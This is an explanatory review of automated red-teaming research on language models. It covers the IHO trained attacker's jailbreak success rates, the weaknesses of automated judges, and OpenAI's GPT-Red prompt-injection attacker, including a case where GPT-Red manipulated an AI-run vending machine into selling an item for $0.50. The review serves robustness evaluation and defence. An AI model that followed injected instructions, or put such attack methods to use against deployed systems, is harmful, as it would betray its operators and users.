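If every developer runs a different search, nobody can tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong defense or a weak search. Image-classifier researchers largely solved this problem with AutoAttack, a standard attack they run on new defenses. Limbach and colleagues propose Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) as a step toward an equivalent for language models. IHO trains an attacking model in cycles. In each cycle, the model writes prompts, a judge scores the target's replies, and training makes the model more likely to write prompts like those that drew high-scoring replies.

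Of the 100 JailbreakBench goals, 60 were used for training and 40 for testing, and each category makes up the same share of both sets. Most attacks in the comparison had 512 tries per goal. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the published results, over eight targets, several with added defenses. Jailbreak-R1 is another trained attacker.

| Attack | 60 training goals | 40 held-out goals |
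|---|---|---|
| IHO | 64% | 70% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 46% | 50% |
| PAIR | 30% | 32% |
| Best-of-N | 23% | 28% |

All four attacks did better on the held-out goals, so those goals were probably easier, as Limbach and colleagues also conclude. IHO rose by 6 points, with no sign overall that it had overfitted the training goals. It may have done so on two targets specially trained to resist attacks, where it fell from 55% to 45% and from 57% to 53% while Jailbreak-R1 improved. But the larger drop, 10 points, is only four of the 40 goals.

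IHO fit its attackers to their target models. Attackers trained on weakly protected models did poorly against strongly protected ones, and vice versa. A standard attack of this kind therefore has to use the same search procedure and rerun it for each defense, because a fixed set of prompts or a single trained attacker would give misleading results.

The judge remains the weakest part. IHO used StrongREJECT both for training and for the main results. One of the researchers then labeled a sample of the judged successes without knowing which attack or target had produced them. Automated judging had overstated success rates by up to 213%, or roughly threefold, though IHO kept a clear lead after correction. To correct the rates, the researchers estimated for each goal the chance that at least one judged success was real, then averaged this chance over all the goals. For a goal with k judged successes,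 it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

with p standing for the share of judged successes that the researcher confirmed. If that share is 30% and a goal has ten judged successes, the formula puts the chance that at least one is real at 97%. This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge misreads much the same reply ten times, the chance is closer to 30%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes systematic failures of judges on unfamiliar material, such as replies to jailbreak attacks, so even the corrected rates may be too high.

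A standard attack would also be an obvious target for defenders to tune against. Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks this way. If defenders do, a low success rate for the standard attack will show only that their defense withstands that attack.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI now trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and uses it to test its models and produce training data for them (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). It works mainly on prompt injection and trains against a group of defending models that learn at the same time, which is a form of coevolution.

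Wallace and colleagues ran into overfitting in early experiments with a single defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker learned, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained on and worse against others. Training against many defenders encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. In an experiment with nine defenders, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others. Wallace and colleagues regard this as a good sign because they want an attacker that can adapt to any new target, so its skill at searching has to generalize, rather than any single attack.

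OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post from the same month, reports that GPT-Red found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of new scenarios, while human attackers found them in 13%. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its aims, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Any one of these successes was enough to show the machine's operators a weakness.

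OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and held out three kinds of data:

- From one large set of attacks, GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and the stronger half was for testing.
- Within each area of use, such as web search, one dataset was only for testing.
- The entire area of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with files and other tools, was only for testing.

This split is stricter than most in published attack research because it holds a whole area out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted just over 50% to 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the test.

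The post's headline figure is much more favorable. GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. The same attacker produced GPT-5.6's training data. The difference between the two results doesn't measure a generalization gap, because the held-out tests covered indirect injections, which arrive through documents and tools, and some of them used attacks chosen for their strength.

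OpenAI also had GPT-Red search for new attacks on each model in a copy of a 2025 red-teaming competition. GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, and the attacks people had written for the competition all failed. The paper and the post differ on whether GPT-5.2 had already been trained on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, so GPT-5.1 is the safer baseline for measuring progress.

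The paper's robustness tests use either GPT-Red or attacks that people wrote before GPT-5.6 existed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try. A stricter test would run a new search against GPT-5.6 with an attacker that was not used in the model's training.
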